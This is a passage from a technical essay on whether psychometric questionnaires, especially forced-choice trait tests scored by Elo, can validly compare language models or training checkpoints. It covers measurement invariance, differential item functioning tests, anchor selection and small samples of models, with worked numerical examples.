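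On this evidence, "model A chooses the secular option more often than model B" is a safer claim than any statement of how secular model A is, provided both models answer the same questions under the same conditions. An order that holds across 20 models may still be unreliable for two similar ones. Didenko and colleagues describe an earlier study by Trhlik and colleagues in which the broad order of nine models was stable across five settings, but the finer rankings were not. Two checkpoints of one model will often have similar scores, so an auditor comparing them would have to show that their order holds across different prompts and situations.

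## Whether the same items measure the same thing in every model

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when each item relates to its trait in the same way for every respondent. Without it, two respondents with the same traits can get different scores. Okada and colleagues assumed invariance when they pooled nine language models and gave each statement the same loading and threshold in all of them. An auditor who anchors two checkpoints on an unchanged trait makes a similar assumption about the word for that trait.

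### What invariance requires of a pair

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition by the statistician William Meredith. Among respondents with the same trait level, the distribution of answers must not depend on the group they belong to. For a forced-choice pair whose items measure traits $a$ and $b$, this means

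$$P(i\text{ over }k\mid\theta_a,\theta_b,\,m)=P(i\text{ over }k\mid\theta_a,\theta_b)$$

for every model $m$ and all trait levels. In the Thurstonian model, the probability depends on the pair's threshold, its two loadings and its error scale, so all of these have to match.

Suppose a questionnaire pairs "I say what I think", which measures candour, with a statement about orderliness. Models A and B are equally candid, and both have a trait level of 0 on orderliness. The auditor scores both models with A's parameters, which are a threshold of 0, a loading of 0.8 on candour and an error scale of 1.

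| How the pair differs in model B | True candour of both | A picks candour | B picks candour | B's estimated candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Threshold of −0.4 | 0 | 50% | 66% | 0.5 |
| Loading of 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Loading of 0.4 | 1.5 | 88% | 73% | 0.75 |

In the second row, B chooses the candour statement more often for a reason unrelated to candour, so the auditor reports that B is half a standard deviation more candid. The error is the threshold shift divided by the loading, so it is larger for items with lower loadings. A different loading causes no error at a trait level of zero, but in the last row it halves B's estimated candour.

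A long questionnaire reduces such errors by averaging over many items. If one of 20 equally informative pairs has shifted, the false difference drops from 0.5 to about 0.025. The trait test by Maiya and colleagues can't average out these errors because each word is the only item for its trait. A word that becomes one logit more appealing gains about 173 Elo points, whether or not the model's character has changed.

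### How items can shift between language models

Two models may understand a trait word differently. One might take "historical" to mean full of references to history, and another to mean old-fashioned. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma compared the words that people and three language models associate with terms from personality and moral psychology. People and models shared fewer than half of the words in the resulting networks. This result doesn't show how much the different associations would affect a model's choices.

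A word's meaning may also depend on the word it is paired with. "Sarcastic" may suggest playfulness next to "arrogant" and hostility next to "supportive". Fu, Kyllonen and Tan (2024), in *From Likert to Forced Choice*, note that users of forced-choice questionnaires commonly assume that a statement's parameters stay the same whatever it is paired with. A trait word's Elo score depends on the same assumption across pairings with as many as 143 other words.

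The evidence that wording matters is stronger. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that rewording personality questionnaires changed the scores of four language models more than it changed people's. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tried to measure the same tendencies with direct statements and with questions about scenarios. The two sets of items ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so at least one set must reflect something other than those tendencies.

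A preference for the first option is easier to handle. If a questionnaire always prints the same statement first, the preference shifts that pair's threshold by an amount that differs between models. Randomizing the order removes that statement's advantage but makes contrasts look smaller. For a model that favours the first option by 2 logits, a true contrast of 2 logits between two words would look like about 1. The auditor can avoid this by recording the order and estimating the preference for the first option separately.

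When a judge identifies the chosen trait, the judge's errors affect what the item measures. Suppose two models each pick "direct" over "diplomatic" half the time. The judge identifies the first model's choices perfectly but mistakes 20% of the second model's direct answers for diplomatic ones, perhaps because they are long. The second model's recorded win rate for "direct" falls to 40%, which puts "direct" 70 Elo points behind "diplomatic". AI judges seem to respond strongly to length. Contreras found that their ratings of verbosity, which covered habits such as unrequested disclaimers and offers, correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

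Refusals can have a similar effect. If a model would pick "sarcastic" over "warm" in 40% of trials but refuses to answer in half of those, "sarcastic" wins only 25% of the remaining trials, and its gap to "warm" grows by 120 Elo points. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related attitudes. The share of items without a valid answer ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closely related to Flash-Lite.

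Missing answers were also unevenly spread across traits. Between a quarter and a third of the extraversion items had no valid answer, compared with under 4% of the dominance items. Some of the missing answers may be formatting failures rather than refusals. Careful wording may prevent many of them. Contreras wrote statements about things language models do, and none of the 25 models refused more than 0.1% of these statements.

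Training on the test's own vocabulary is the hardest problem for an auditor of character training. If the training text for a remorseful persona often praises remorse, the model may learn to pick the word "remorseful" without apologising more often. Sühr and colleagues make a similar argument about MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its average, but it would be absurd to say it had become more intelligent in general. An auditor could check whether a model has only learned to pick the word by adding synonyms that the training text never used, such as "contrite". If "remorseful" rises by 300 points and "contrite" doesn't move, the training probably changed the model's preference for the word more than the trait.

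### Testing a pair for differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a particular item, in which respondents from two groups answer it differently although their trait levels are equal. In a forced-choice test, the item is a whole pair or block, because the response to one statement depends on the others. Stark, Joo and Lee (2020), in *Detecting DIF in Multidimensional Forced Choice Measures*, developed a test for DIF under the Thurstonian model.

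The analyst fits the model to both groups at once and holds the loadings and thresholds of some anchor blocks equal across the groups, which puts the groups on a common scale. The other blocks get separate parameters in each group. For each of these blocks, the analyst then tests whether the parameters differ between the groups by more than sampling error. One way is to refit the model with that block's parameters held equal and see whether the fit gets clearly worse.

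Stark, Joo and Lee used the Wald test, which requires fitting the model only once. For a single parameter, the test divides the squared difference between the groups by the square of that difference's standard error. If a pair's threshold is 0 in one group and −0.4 in the other, and the difference has a standard error of 0.1, the result is 16, which is above the 3.84 cutoff for significance at the usual 5% level.

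This design, called a free baseline, detected nearly all large shifts in big simulated samples. The alternative, a constrained baseline, holds every block equal except the one under test, so it treats any other shifted blocks as if they had not shifted.

The free baseline has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the analyst has to choose anchors before knowing which blocks have shifted. Plantz (2024), in *Advancing Validity Evidence and Methodology for Forced-Choice Assessment*, simulated the effect of choosing the wrong anchors. The table shows results for a test of five traits with 20 blocks of three statements each. Six of the blocks served as anchors. In 40% of the blocks, one statement was more appealing to the second group by 0.6 units of utility.

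| Respondents per group | Anchors that had shifted | Sound blocks wrongly flagged | Shifted blocks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 3% | 99% |
| 500 | Half | 6% | 99% |
| 500 | All | 87% | 74% |
| 1,000 | None | 5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Half | 8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | All | 99% | 90% |

In this test, the method still worked when only some of the anchors had shifted, but it failed when all of them had. It then compared unshifted blocks with shifted anchors and wrongly flagged those blocks as shifted, and doubling the sample made these false positives more likely. Smaller shifts were also harder to detect. With unshifted anchors and 500 respondents per group, the method missed a shift of 0.3 in 42% of cases.

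An auditor can't apply this method to the trait test as it stands, because a trait represented by a single word has no second item to compare it with. The auditor would first have to group the words into broader traits.

### Why a shift in every item goes unnoticed

Even with many items per trait, the test can detect only items that behave differently from the rest. Suppose that training makes every item for trait $a$ more appealing, each by its loading times some amount $d$, and leaves the trait itself alone. The average utility of item $i$ becomes

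$$\mu_i+\lambda_i d+\lambda_i\theta_a=\mu_i+\lambda_i(\theta_a+d)$$

The right-hand side is the utility of an unchanged item for a respondent whose trait has risen by $d$. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no test of fit can distinguish between them.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, show the same thing for rating scales. They also show that if one group's loadings are all larger by the same factor, the difference can appear in the analysis as a wider spread of trait levels in that group.

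Wallin and Huang therefore assume that most items have stayed the same. Their method penalises every departure from invariance to select among explanations that fit equally well. This is reasonable when only a few statements are faulty. But suppose a warmth scale has five equally loaded items, and training on warm-sounding text makes four of them more appealing by 0.5 without making the model any warmer. The method would estimate that warmth rose by 0.5 and identify the fifth item, the only sound one, as having shifted. Wallin and Huang warn that their results should be interpreted cautiously when shifts are widespread, and character training could easily affect most of the words for a trait.

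Evidence from outside the questionnaire can show which explanation is right. Contreras compared the 25 models' descriptions of themselves with ratings by 151 people who read samples of the models' replies. The average correlation over five traits was only 0.09, although the models' answers to the items for each trait were highly consistent. Items can therefore form a consistent scale and still be a poor measure of how models behave.

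### What tests of invariance have found

The most direct studies compare language models with people. Sühr and colleagues examined the personality questionnaire item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. But the runs differed only through random sampling, so the result describes how one model's answers fluctuate. The loading across different models could be higher or lower.

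Zhang and Ma used newer models as "digital twins", giving each one information about a real person and asking it to answer a personality questionnaire as that person. In their first set of comparisons, no model's loadings matched people's, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. The models also differed from one another. The items grouped into the expected five traits in Gemma 4 31B's answers whatever information it received, but in Qwen 3.5 Plus's answers they did so with only one of the sets of information.

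*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five models a questionnaire about study habits and found that the trait structure established in people fitted none of them well. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, the models scored from 0.71 (LLaMA) to 0.83 (GPT). If the items don't group into the same traits in two models, the models' trait levels can't be compared on a shared scale.

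Studies across languages keep the model the same and change the wording. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that some personality scores shifted by 6 to 9% when models took the test in a language other than English. Shao and colleagues found that switching between English and Chinese could raise one score and lower another in the same model. Neither study is a formal test of invariance, because a model might actually behave differently in another language.

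The largest formal test comes from ability benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) analysed about 100 models' answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in seven. The anchors were the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks. Of the remaining questions, 48% in mathematics and 32% in general knowledge were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. The average shifts were 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge.

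Difficulty was nevertheless the most stable property of the questions. Its rank order correlated at about 0.5 between languages, compared with about 0.1 for discrimination, which is the equivalent of a loading. The low correlation for discrimination is a bad sign for the Thurstonian method, which recovers levels from differences in loadings. However, a translated mathematics problem is very different from a trait word, and the models in this study were the same in every language, so an auditor can't use these figures to estimate how many trait words would shift between two models tested in English.

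### Too few models to calibrate the items

Plantz's simulations had at least 1,000 respondents, whereas a typical study of language models has about a dozen, and loadings are less precise with fewer respondents. If two items correlate at 0.5 in a sample of 12 models, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.10 to 0.83. With 25 models it runs from 0.13 to 0.75, and with 1,000 respondents from 0.45 to 0.55.

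Tests for item shifts have the same problem. Suppose the strength of a preference varies between models with a standard deviation of 1, and repeated trials measure it exactly in each model. The difference between the averages of two groups of 12 models would still have a standard error of 0.41, so a threshold shift of 0.4 could not be distinguished from chance.

Contreras collected about 258,000 answers by giving each of the 25 models 300 new items and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 30 times. The analysis weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted as one respondent. When Contreras left out any one developer's models, at least 90% of the items in the final scales stayed on their original traits. But OpenAI's four models had largely determined what the verbosity scale measured. Without them, the verbosity loadings matched the original ones at only 0.61, on an index where 0.95 counts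 as equivalent.

Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the thousands of models available for download derive from a few base models. They also ask what a representative sample of language models would be. A publisher of human tests can aim for a representative sample of English-speaking adults, but the population of language models changes with every release.

Personas are an easy way to add respondents, but they may not differ from one another in the same ways that models do. Zhang and Ma explain that telling a model to answer as a 65-year-old may also bring in assumptions about retirement, health and income, which could distort the loadings. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 models answered a Big Five questionnaire as various personas. Their answers were as consistent as people's, with average reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.86, but the scores correlated with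 the models' behaviour at only about 0.06.

Invariance can also fail between personas. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared simulated men and women. Requiring equal loadings lowered the fit index only from 0.954 to 0.953. Also requiring equal intercepts, which serve the same role as thresholds on a rating scale, lowered it to 0.932. By a common rule, a drop of more than 0.01 counts as a failure of invariance.

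Checkpoints from one training run are no better a sample, because they differ mainly in whatever that run was changing. If the run makes a model both warmer and more formal, the scores for words about warmth and formality will rise together, and those words may look like items for a single trait.

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that psychologists can't run on people. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change a model directly and observe whether its scores respond as expected. An auditor could train Llama and Qwen to be warmer and see whether the scores for the same words change in both. Suppose "warm" and "gentle" start with equal scores in each model. After training, they are still equal in Llama, but in Qwen "warm" leads by 200 Elo points, far more than the standard error of about 27. Neither an unknown constant nor a different unit could create a gap between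 equal scores, so at least one of the words works differently in the two models.

The "loving" persona that Maiya and colleagues trained into three models would be a good case to try this on. The auditor should leave out the word "loving", since the training may have taught the models to favour it. Human raters would also have to confirm that the models' replies became warmer, because the scores would look the same if training had only taught the models to favour warm-sounding words.
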